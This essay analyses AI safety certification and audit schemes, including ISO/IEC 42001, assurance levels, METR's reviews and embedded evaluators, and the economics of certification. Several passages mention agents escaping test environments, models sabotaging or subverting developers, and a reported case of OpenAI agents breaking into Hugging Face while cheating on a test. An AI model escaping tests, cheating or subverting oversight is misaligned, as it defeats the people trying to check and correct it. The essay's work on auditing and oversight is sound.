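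It is doubtful that OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and the tracking site StackPosture list it as a holder, but OpenAI's own pages don't confirm this. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which business products have passed audits for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, all of which concern security or privacy. It has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO certificates, none of them for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may hold a certificate that it doesn't list, but companies usually publicize credentials they have paid for. Buyers who need the certification can ask OpenAI for proof.

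### What Anthropic announced and what the standard covers

Anthropic (2025) presented its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. Most of this claim is fair, because the standard requires a process for identifying, assessing and treating risks. The word "comprehensive" is harder to support, because the holder chooses the certificate's scope.

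The announcement lists the framework's main elements, including policies and assigned roles, which the standard directly requires. It also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" to verify that systems behave as intended. The standard requires monitoring but sets no pass mark for tests of a model, so "rigorous" is Anthropic's own description. Anthropic also hoped the certificate would give people further assurance of its strong commitment to AI safety. The standard requires a narrower commitment from senior managers, who must show that they support the management system, for example by giving it enough resources.

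The standard also doesn't require an auditor to judge whether a developer's safety limits are strict enough, and Anthropic never claims that Schellman judged the limits in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers could still think the auditor had endorsed the policy, because the announcement describes the certificate as building on it and Anthropic elsewhere writes that such certifications validate its "risk frameworks". A certified developer can loosen its own limits and keep its certificate if it follows its procedures in doing so. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its pledge to pause development, a decision the certificate leaves to the company.

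### How a cautious and a permissive developer can both pass

Suppose two developers have built equally capable models. Each estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will help someone kill more than a thousand people. One developer is cautious about such risks and the other is permissive.

| Step in the standard | Cautious developer | Permissive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Set risk criteria | Accepts at most 1 in 100,000 | Accepts at most 1 in 100 |
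| Assess the risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Compare it with the criteria | Too high | Acceptable |
| Treat the risk | Adds safeguards that cut it to 1 in 200,000 | Records why it needs no more safeguards |
| Accept what remains | A manager approves 1 in 200,000 | A manager approves 1 in 1,000 |
| Result of the audit | Pass | Pass |

The permissive developer exposes the public to 200 times as much risk as the other, yet both receive the same certificate. An auditor would have some grounds for objecting if the permissive developer had left the catastrophe out or made up a tiny probability, because the standard calls for an assessment of harm to society and a procedure that can produce valid results. The developer must also commit to meeting applicable requirements, which would include any legal limit on risk. Without such a limit, the standard doesn't rule out a risk of 1 in 100.

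The cautious developer could even do worse in the audit. If it cut the risk to 1 in 200,000 but released the model before a manager had approved the remaining risk, the auditor could record a failure to meet the standard. The permissive developer, having obtained every required approval, would have no failures on its report. Companies therefore have some reason to make their own rules undemanding, since those are easier to follow consistently.

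The permissive developer must at least make its choice explicit and keep records, which a court or regulator might later demand. Others would probably never see those records, because the standard doesn't require a company to publish its risk criteria. Safety frameworks rarely provide this information either, since SaferAI found every company it assessed weak on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

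### The case for certifying a process

The standard sets no ceiling on risk, and its defenders can reasonably answer critics that no single number could suit both a bank's chatbot and a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Assigned responsibility, risk assessment and good records are useful in both cases, and an auditor can check for them without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. DNV adds that AI laws differ between regions, so a company operating in several benefits from one recognised way of governing its AI. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that it is hard for rigid laws to keep up with the technology, whereas standards had given his company a structure for managing risk.

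Following set processes also makes stricter checks possible. In Brundage and colleagues' example, an auditor reruns a developer's tests and checks its release decision. The auditor needs a written rule, records of the original tests and the name of whoever gave approval. A developer with a working management system should have all of these for the products in scope.

This is the best argument for the certificate, but it supports certification only as a first step. A certified company doesn't have to let anyone carry out the stricter check, and the records that matter most for catastrophic risk may belong to a research division the certificate doesn't cover. The certificate also doesn't replace the separate European standard for high-risk AI systems.

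### STAR levels as an alternative to pass or fail

Some schemes show how much outside checking has taken place. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) register has a Level 1 for self-assessment, in which a company fills in a standard questionnaire about its own security controls, and a Level 2 for third-party audits. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) puts those products at Level 1, with answers last updated in June 2025.

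The difference is informative, but a company can move from Level 1 to Level 2 without improving its safeguards.

A level can also understate how much outsiders have examined a company's products. OpenAI is listed at Level 1, but its business products have passed outside security audits under other schemes. Labels can change too. In March 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) carried a Level 2 heading. The current listing instead shows Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under "Partner Entries", with the same October 2025 date.

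STAR began with cloud security and privacy, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has since extended it with a set of controls for AI. Adding similar levels to ISO/IEC 42001 would let buyers distinguish a company that had assessed itself from one that had passed an audit. Buyers still couldn't tell a cautious developer from a permissive one if both had passed the same audit, unless the scheme also set a limit on risk or required developers to publish their own limits.

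## Assurance levels and how far an audit can be relied on

The AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, are a finer scale than STAR's. At each step from AAL-1 to AAL-4, the auditor generally works longer, sees more and takes less on trust.

Accountants make a similar distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor does enough work to report that nothing they saw looked wrong. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence and lets the auditor state positively that the accounts are right, although it is not a guarantee. AAL-1 is close to limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call it an audit.

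### What an auditor does at each level

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as the authors judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through the developer's interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; sampled logs; full safety cases; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
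| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff; internal messages about safety; records of computing use | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so the dates for those two levels depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers no more than about a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

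At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company's staff say at face value. This level of audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, models the auditor was never told about, and any deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

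An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. These checks expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, and let the auditor conclude, for example, that the company followed its own rule for approving a release. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss secret training runs and sophisticated fraud.

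At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope. The auditor tracks how the company uses its computing hardware, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained computing time. The auditor can then conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Most concealment would fail, but a company could still fool the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

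At AAL-4, auditors draw on arms control and assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. They test hardware for tampering, offer bounties to whistleblowers, and look for even small hidden training runs. In one example, hardware records confirm that a company has kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks. Entirely new methods of evasion could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

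### Why "AAL-3" is not a grade

Suppose auditors examine how well four developers detect AI agents that try to escape from a test environment.

| | Monitoring appears good | Monitoring appears poor |
|---|---|---|
| High assurance (AAL-3) | Developer A: after two years with full access, auditors confirm that it catches nearly every attempt | Developer B: after two years with full access, auditors confirm that it misses most attempts |
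| Low assurance (AAL-1) | Developer C: in three weeks of limited tests, auditors see no failure | Developer D: in three weeks of limited tests, auditors see several failures |

Developer B could truthfully display a badge reading "AAL-3", while developer C could claim only "AAL-1". A buyer used to star ratings would probably prefer B, even though its monitoring is known to be bad. The badge would be less misleading if it also showed the auditor's conclusion, the scope and the date.

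In practice, B might fix the fault before the report came out, which Brundage and colleagues expect to be common, or might not display the badge. An AAL-3 badge could therefore be some evidence of safety, but only because of what developers choose to fix and display.

A low assurance level weakens a clean result much more than a damaging one. If auditors watched an agent escape, a longer audit wouldn't change that fact. But the reliability of a clean result depends on how often the audit would have missed a problem. Suppose 100 of 200 developers have poor monitoring. A short audit catches 40 of them, a deep audit catches 95, and neither faults a sound developer. The short audit passes 160 developers, of which 60 (37.5%) have poor monitoring. The deep audit passes 105, of which five (about 5%) do.

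Nobody has measured these rates for real AI audits, and more access won't raise them much if the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are very informative beyond the test settings. AAL-3 therefore indicates how thoroughly an auditor looked, and the high confidence it is meant to provide depends on better testing methods.

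### Four errors of scope

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can lead to an abstraction error, their term for mistaking a verdict on a part for a verdict on the whole.

An auditor may examine only the developer's best-behaved system, but developers run many models at once, including research versions, special versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An accurate audit of ChatGPT alone could have missed this risk.

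The audited system may also change. A developer can keep the same model but loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. AAL-2 reduces this problem by checking that the audited system matches the one in use.

A system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it when someone splits it into innocent-looking pieces across several conversations. Software that lets a model take many steps by itself creates further opportunities for harm. The whole system is also harder to test than its parts. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the results at each step.

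Finally, a developer may protect its public product well but secure its internal systems poorly. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

Brundage wants auditors to examine whole companies because of these errors, and he also made this case on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). An AAL-1 audit can rule out only a few of these errors and provides little information about the company beyond the one system it covers.

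### Why findings should lapse when their assumptions fail

Suppose an auditor reports in March that a model's filters block nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. In April, the developer loosens the filters because they also block legitimate security researchers. A certificate with a fixed one-year term would remain valid until the following March, although its main finding was true for only a month.

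A shorter term would help with the filters but waste effort elsewhere, since a company's management structure may not change for years. Brundage and colleagues therefore time each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would track the settings that change daily. The conditions attached to each finding would include the model version, safety settings and form of release, and a material change to any of them would suspend or downgrade the finding until someone had reviewed it. Aviation already has a version of this rule, which requires an organisation to seek an amended certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

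It is hard to decide which changes are material enough to suspend a certificate. If every software update did so, the certificate would almost never be valid, but a developer allowed to decide for itself would have a reason to call large changes small. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold for AI, so automatic expiry remains an aim.

### Which audits have taken place

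Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. The evidence included tests of the models' abilities, observations of their behaviour in use and information about safeguards. METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review, the weakness Brundage and colleagues attribute to AAL-1.

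METR has published several further assessments in 2026. In March it reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also reported that month that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is typical for AAL-1, but the tests went deeper into the company's internal systems than AAL-1 requires.

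Outside reviewers have also published unfavourable findings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. The reviewers thought the survey of model use that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. They were criticising Anthropic's argument, and the risk itself could still be low.

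For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence about whether agents could cause harm inside the companies. The assessment looks closer to AAL-2 because it covers internal systems and company practices. However, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, so readers cannot check all of it.

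No auditor appears to have published an audit that fully meets the description of AAL-2 by mid-2026, when the authors thought the level could be ready. They had made that date conditional on investment in common methods and in ways of protecting companies' secrets. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes his organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to be the auditor itself.

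The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that practice is still far from the higher assurance levels. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

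### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the research organisation GovAI, argues that evaluators need this access because many risks depend on how developers use their models internally. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

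Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and that already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide reported in October. It then gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that this access excludes user data, legal information and details of how the models are built. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's permission, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need its approval to publish.

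Early in its preparations, in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would matter to evaluators who depend on interviews.

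On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine, under its agreement, whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

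The table compares the terms of METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Substantive talks with staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance require OpenAI's involvement |
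| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can request redactions in predefined categories | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators can disclose about limits | That Anthropic removed something, without revealing what | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something staff said |

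The other three OpenAI assessments cover different subjects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

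These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

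Access to internal messages about safety is part of AAL-3 but not AAL-2. Without it, evaluators can still do useful work on OpenAI's models and monitoring, but they will find it harder to discover whether managers overruled worried staff. Apollo's months on site, access to unreleased models and conversations with staff resemble AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic seems broader, but its exclusions rule out AAL-3. Neither company's embedded evaluators appear to have published findings yet. These agreements are voluntary, but Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reported that a California state expert group is considering whether to require embedded evaluators.

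### Objections about cost and confidentiality

Audit fees are modest for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, according to Tom's Guide. An AAL-3 audit costing $5 million a year would be 2.5% of that. Smaller developers would find even AAL-1 expensive, and careful developers would be at a disadvantage if careless rivals avoided the cost. Brundage and colleagues answer that audits should be deeper where mistakes would do more harm, and that nearly all leading developers should take part. They expect automation to make audits cheaper, but admit that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power.

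A shortage of people is probably a bigger obstacle. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some areas unexamined. AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch and wanted $13 million to support 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage and colleagues propose having a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and training academics to join audits. Both would take time, and a rush to recruit could lower standards. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competing auditors will always put speed and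 cost ahead of safety. Fixed requirements for access and duration at each level would make the crudest shortcuts easier to spot.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a company most needs to protect. An auditor could leak a model or pass one client's trade secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, use monitored computers and divide sensitive material among separate teams. GovAI also lists tighter security as an advantage of embedding evaluators. More ambitious methods would let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. These methods are still too inefficient for the largest models, and an early trial of a related technique with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only small systems.

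These precautions protect companies from careless or dishonest auditors, but a company could also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration and having auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. Apollo and METR can tell readers that something is missing, but the published terms mention no arbitrator who could order OpenAI or Anthropic to release it.

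## What a tier tells a reader when most developers reach it

Most people see only the badge or tier an audit produces, however deep the audit goes. How much they can learn from that result depends on how often good developers get it and how often bad ones do.

Suppose that 100 of 200 developers are sound, meaning that a thorough inspection would find their safeguards adequate, and that buyers can't tell which. A certifier gives its badge to 90 of the sound developers and mistakenly to 30 of the unsound ones. Of the 120 holders, 90 are sound, so seeing the badge should raise a buyer's estimate of the chance that a developer is sound from 50% to 75%. Only ten of the 80 developers without a badge, or 12.5%, are sound.

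This applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The buyer starts with even odds that a developer is sound. Sound developers are three times as likely as unsound ones to have the badge (90% versus 30%), so the buyer multiplies the odds by three. That gives odds of three to one, or a 75% chance that a developer with the badge is sound.

If the certifier becomes lenient and gives the badge to 98 sound and 90 unsound developers, the ratio is barely above one, and a holder's chance of being sound is only 52%. A missing badge is still a bad sign, because just two of the 12 developers without one are sound (about 17%), but buyers will rarely meet such a developer.

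### Measuring the information in bits

Information theory has a measure that combines the badge's effect when it is present with its effect when it is missing. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the chance that a developer is sound is *p*, the buyer's remaining uncertainty in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the buyer is certain either way.

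Before seeing any badge, the buyer has one bit of uncertainty about each developer. The stricter badge leaves 0.81 bits for a developer that holds it and 0.54 for one that doesn't. Since 60% of developers hold it, the average is 0.70 bits, so the badge removes about 0.30. The generous badge leaves almost the whole bit for the 94% of developers that hold it and 0.65 bits for the rest, so it removes only about 0.02 on average.

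The problem is worse when there are few developers. If six of twelve developers are sound and the certifier is generous, there is a 47% chance that all twelve get the badge. Buyers then can't use it to choose between them.

Bits measure a change in belief, which may be worth nothing to someone whose decision stays the same. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, describes how published health insurance ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change plans. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 when averaged over all the retirees. An AI buyer who requires at least a 70% chance that a developer is sound could act on the stricter badge, but the generous one would not change the buyer's decision.

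### A low bar or better developers

Nearly every developer could also have a badge because nearly all of them have improved. Suppose the certifier still passes 90% of sound developers and 30% of unsound ones, but 190 of the 200 developers are now sound. It will then award 174 badges, three of them to unsound developers.

| | Original badge | Lower bar | Better developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound developers, out of 200 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
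| Badge holders | 120 | 188 | 174 |
| Chance that a holder is sound | 75% | 52% | 98% |
| Chance that a non-holder is sound | 12.5% | 17% | 73% |
| Information per developer | 0.30 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.07 bits |

A buyer who knows only that most developers have the badge can't tell whether the standard fell or the developers improved. The badge carries little information either way, but almost half of badge holders are unsound if the standard fell, compared with less than 2% if developers improved.

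A badge that no longer separates developers can therefore still mark a useful minimum. If developers have improved, a buyer who needs an adequate supplier rather than the best can choose among badge holders on price. Most of that reassurance comes from the general improvement, since 95% of all developers are sound, but the badge still cuts the risk of picking an unsound one from 5% to under 2%. The badge is more informative about a newcomer. A buyer who sees a 50% chance that an unknown developer is sound can raise that estimate to 75% on seeing the badge. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that parents choosing child care respond less to accreditation when a centre is old and has a reputation, which suggests that they reason in a similar way.

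To find out why most developers reach a tier, a reader could first check whether its requirements have changed. If they haven't, a rising pass rate suggests that developers have improved or auditors have become laxer. The standard may also have been easy from the start, as may be true of ISO/IEC 42001, which CEPA describes as AI's first global trust mark.

A better test is to put some holders through a harder inspection that they haven't prepared for. In the example, a random sample of 20 holders would include about ten unsound developers if the standard had become easier to meet, and probably none if developers had improved. If there were only a dozen developers, an inspector could examine them all. Certifiers could help with less work by publishing how many applicants fail and the scores of those that pass. Scores far above the pass mark would be evidence of real improvement if the scoring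 had stayed the same.

### How a second tier can restore information

The certifier in the low-bar example can make its badges informative again by adding a higher tier, without taking any badges away. Suppose its auditors have detailed scores, and it awards a new "gold" badge to 60 of the sound developers and five of the unsound ones. The other 123 holders keep the ordinary badge.

A gold holder now has a 92% chance of being sound, compared with 31% for an ordinary holder. Together the tiers provide about 0.29 bits of information, nearly as much as the original strict badge, although 188 of 200 developers still hold a badge. This works only if the score that decides who gets gold is related to soundness, and a score for neat paperwork might not be.

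It is odd that so many certifiers offer only a pass when finer tiers look so useful, and that developers don't publish their excellent results. Economists have modeled both puzzles, but few of their assumptions suit the AI industry.

### Why good developers don't reveal everything

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why sellers might reveal their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose five developers have safeguards worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to buyers, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers value each at the average, 30, so the developer with safeguards worth 50 gains by publishing its figure. The average of the silent four is then 25, so the developer at 40 publishes too. The same reasoning leads the developers at 30 and then 20 to publish, a process economists call unravelling. Only the worst developer stays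 silent, and buyers can infer that its safeguards are worth 10.

Even a modest cost of proof stops the process early. If proof costs 8, the developers worth 50, 40 and 30 still publish. The developer worth 20 would be left with 12 after paying, but if it stays silent, buyers will value it at 15, the average of the bottom two. It therefore stays silent, and buyers can't tell the two weakest developers apart.

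Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind full unravelling. The table compares each with a market of about a dozen AI developers.

| Assumption | Fit |
|---|---|
| Quality has one well-defined dimension | Poor: outside raters disagree partly because they measure different things |
| Sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers don't | Partial: a developer knows which tests it ran, but not everything its model can do |
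| Disclosure is free | Poor: audits cost money, and some details would help attackers |
| Sellers do not react strategically to particular rivals | Poor: a dozen developers can watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Doubtful where the harm would fall on strangers |
| Buyers are alike | Poor: a bank and a hobbyist need different safeguards |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful: many don't know which ratings exist |
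| Everyone knows how quality is distributed | Partial: the developers are easy to list, but their quality is not |

Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that even when disclosure is free, both good and bad firms may stay silent if better-informed buyers would become more sensitive to price, because the resulting competition would reduce everyone's profits. For example, if audits showed that two developers had equally good safeguards, their customers might ask for discounts.

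Unravelling often fails outside AI too. Food companies could cheaply state how much fat was in their salad dressing, but before American law required it, many makers of fattier dressings didn't. The unlabelled dressings also varied widely in fat content, so shoppers could infer little from a missing label. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of insurer that provides care through its own network, volunteered for public quality reports. Some let the assessor measure them, then told it not to publish the results under their names. The ones that published were better on average, but the two groups overlapped.

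AI developers have recently become less willing to volunteer information. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index team approached for its 2025 edition agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024, though the team did not approach exactly the same companies in both years. If the unravelling argument worked well here, the first companies to report should have put pressure on the rest.

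### Why a certifier might pass almost everyone

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that a monopoly certifier may maximise its profits by revealing only whether a seller meets some minimum standard, so it may have no interest in telling buyers more.

In the extreme version, the certifier passes everyone except the very worst. Suppose developers' safeguards are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with an average of 50. Buyers pay about 50 for a certified developer's safeguards and almost nothing for an uncertified one's, since they assume that only the worst would lack a certificate. Even a developer whose safeguards are worth 5 will therefore pay the certifier nearly 50 for a certificate. The certifier collects a large fee from almost everyone, and buyers still value each certified developer's safeguards at about 50, as they would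 have without any certificates.

The model assumes that there is one certifier, that developers know their own quality and can't change it, and that buyers assume the worst of a developer without a certificate. AI has more than one certifier. AIUC owns AIUC-1, but several bodies certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. The assumption about buyers also seems too strong, because a buyer may not know that a certificate exists, or may think that a developer without one never applied. If a developer loses little revenue by going without a certificate, the certifier can't charge Lizzeri's large fee.

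A certifier of AI safety also cannot treat quality as fixed. If it passes almost everyone, developers have no reason to improve in order to earn its certificate. Dranove and Jin cite later work by Lizzeri with Gian Luigi Albano, in which the certifier commits to its grading rule before sellers decide how much to invest. This can make the certificate more informative, because rewarding better quality gives the certifier a more valuable certificate to sell.

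Low standards can also come from the developers themselves. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose which test to take and whether to publish the result. Simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, with a lower standard than a social planner would set. In the paper's model, a monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard than the sellers would choose and tests fewer of them, so a single dominant certifier need not have a low standard. AI companies, like these sellers, often decide what will be examined, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

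### When coarse grades inform better than exact scores

Even a certifier that cares only about informing the public may have good reason to hide exact scores. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) assumes that sellers volunteer for certification, that applying is costly, and that no seller wants a certificate showing it barely passed.

Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying costs as much as 40 points of quality are worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers above 80 apply. A developer at exactly 80 does equally well either way. If it applies, it is left with 40 after the cost. If it doesn't, buyers assume its quality is 40, the average of everyone below 80.

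If the certifier publishes only a pass at 50, buyers will value holders at 75 on average and other developers at 25. The gain of 50 exceeds the cost of certification, so every developer above 50 applies. Buyers' typical error about a developer's quality falls from 21 points to 14, even though they see no scores. An "honors" scheme cuts the error to 10 points by giving a plain pass to developers between 40 and 80 and publishing exact scores above 80.

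Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that under their assumptions the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honors grading. But the case for pass-fail depends on a high cost of applying. If applying cost only 10 points in the example, exact scores would leave a typical error of less than 3 points, while pass-fail would leave 14.

The largest AI developers can easily afford an auditor's fee. Their main burden may be giving outsiders access to secrets, and nobody has estimated what that would cost them. The model's other assumptions fit less well, since it treats quality as fixed, known to the developer and perfectly measurable. A dozen developers also can't be spread smoothly along a scale. If ten of them score between 60 and 70, raising the pass mark from 59 to 71 could turn a badge that nearly every developer holds into one that almost none can get.

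AI ratings do match the prediction that coarse grades should be more common when a certifier needs the company's cooperation. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only five had more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. Among AI ratings, SaferAI can assess a published framework without the developer's permission, and it reports percentages. ISO/IEC 42001 certification requires developers to apply, and the certificate shows only a pass.

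The model also explains why a voluntary scheme might have several tiers. A modest grade may be worthless to a developer that buyers already rate highly, but valuable to one they expect to be much worse. Separate tiers give both a reason to apply. This seems to fit AI, where well-known developers and newcomers have very different reputations.

Dubey and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Grading Exams*, study how grading affects effort, assuming that students care mainly about their rank in class. A strong student might score 95 with work and 85 without, while a weak one never gets above 50. With exact marks, the strong student comes first either way and can relax. If every score from 40 to 89 earns a B, relaxing means sharing a grade with the weak student, so the strong one has a reason to work for an A.

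Dubey and Geanakoplos find that when students' abilities differ widely, the best absolute grading scale is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are top-quality students. A top tier that most developers reach would therefore do little to motivate the best of them. Dubey and Geanakoplos also prove that an absolute scale is better than grading on a curve, as long as students' scores are independent.

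Developers differ widely, as the model assumes, but its other assumptions fit less well. Developers may care about their position in a published ranking, but they also care about contracts, for which a pass may be enough. Their scores aren't independent either, because they copy each other's safety policies and the same reviewers often grade all of them. The model is still useful as a reason to think a demanding top tier could keep the leading developers trying to improve, though it doesn't show where to set the threshold for AI developers.

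### How refrigerator makers responded to ENERGY STAR

Any pass mark with a reward gives companies a reason to stop just above it. ENERGY STAR, a US government label for efficient products, gives unusually clear evidence because refrigerators' electricity use is easy to measure. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) compared the refrigerator models on sale with the legal limit on electricity use and the label's stricter limit.

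Most refrigerator models clustered just within either the legal limit or the ENERGY STAR limit, and few were much better than the label required. This makes commercial sense, since Houde found that certified refrigerators sold for 1% to 6% more, while further improvements cost the manufacturer money without earning a better label.

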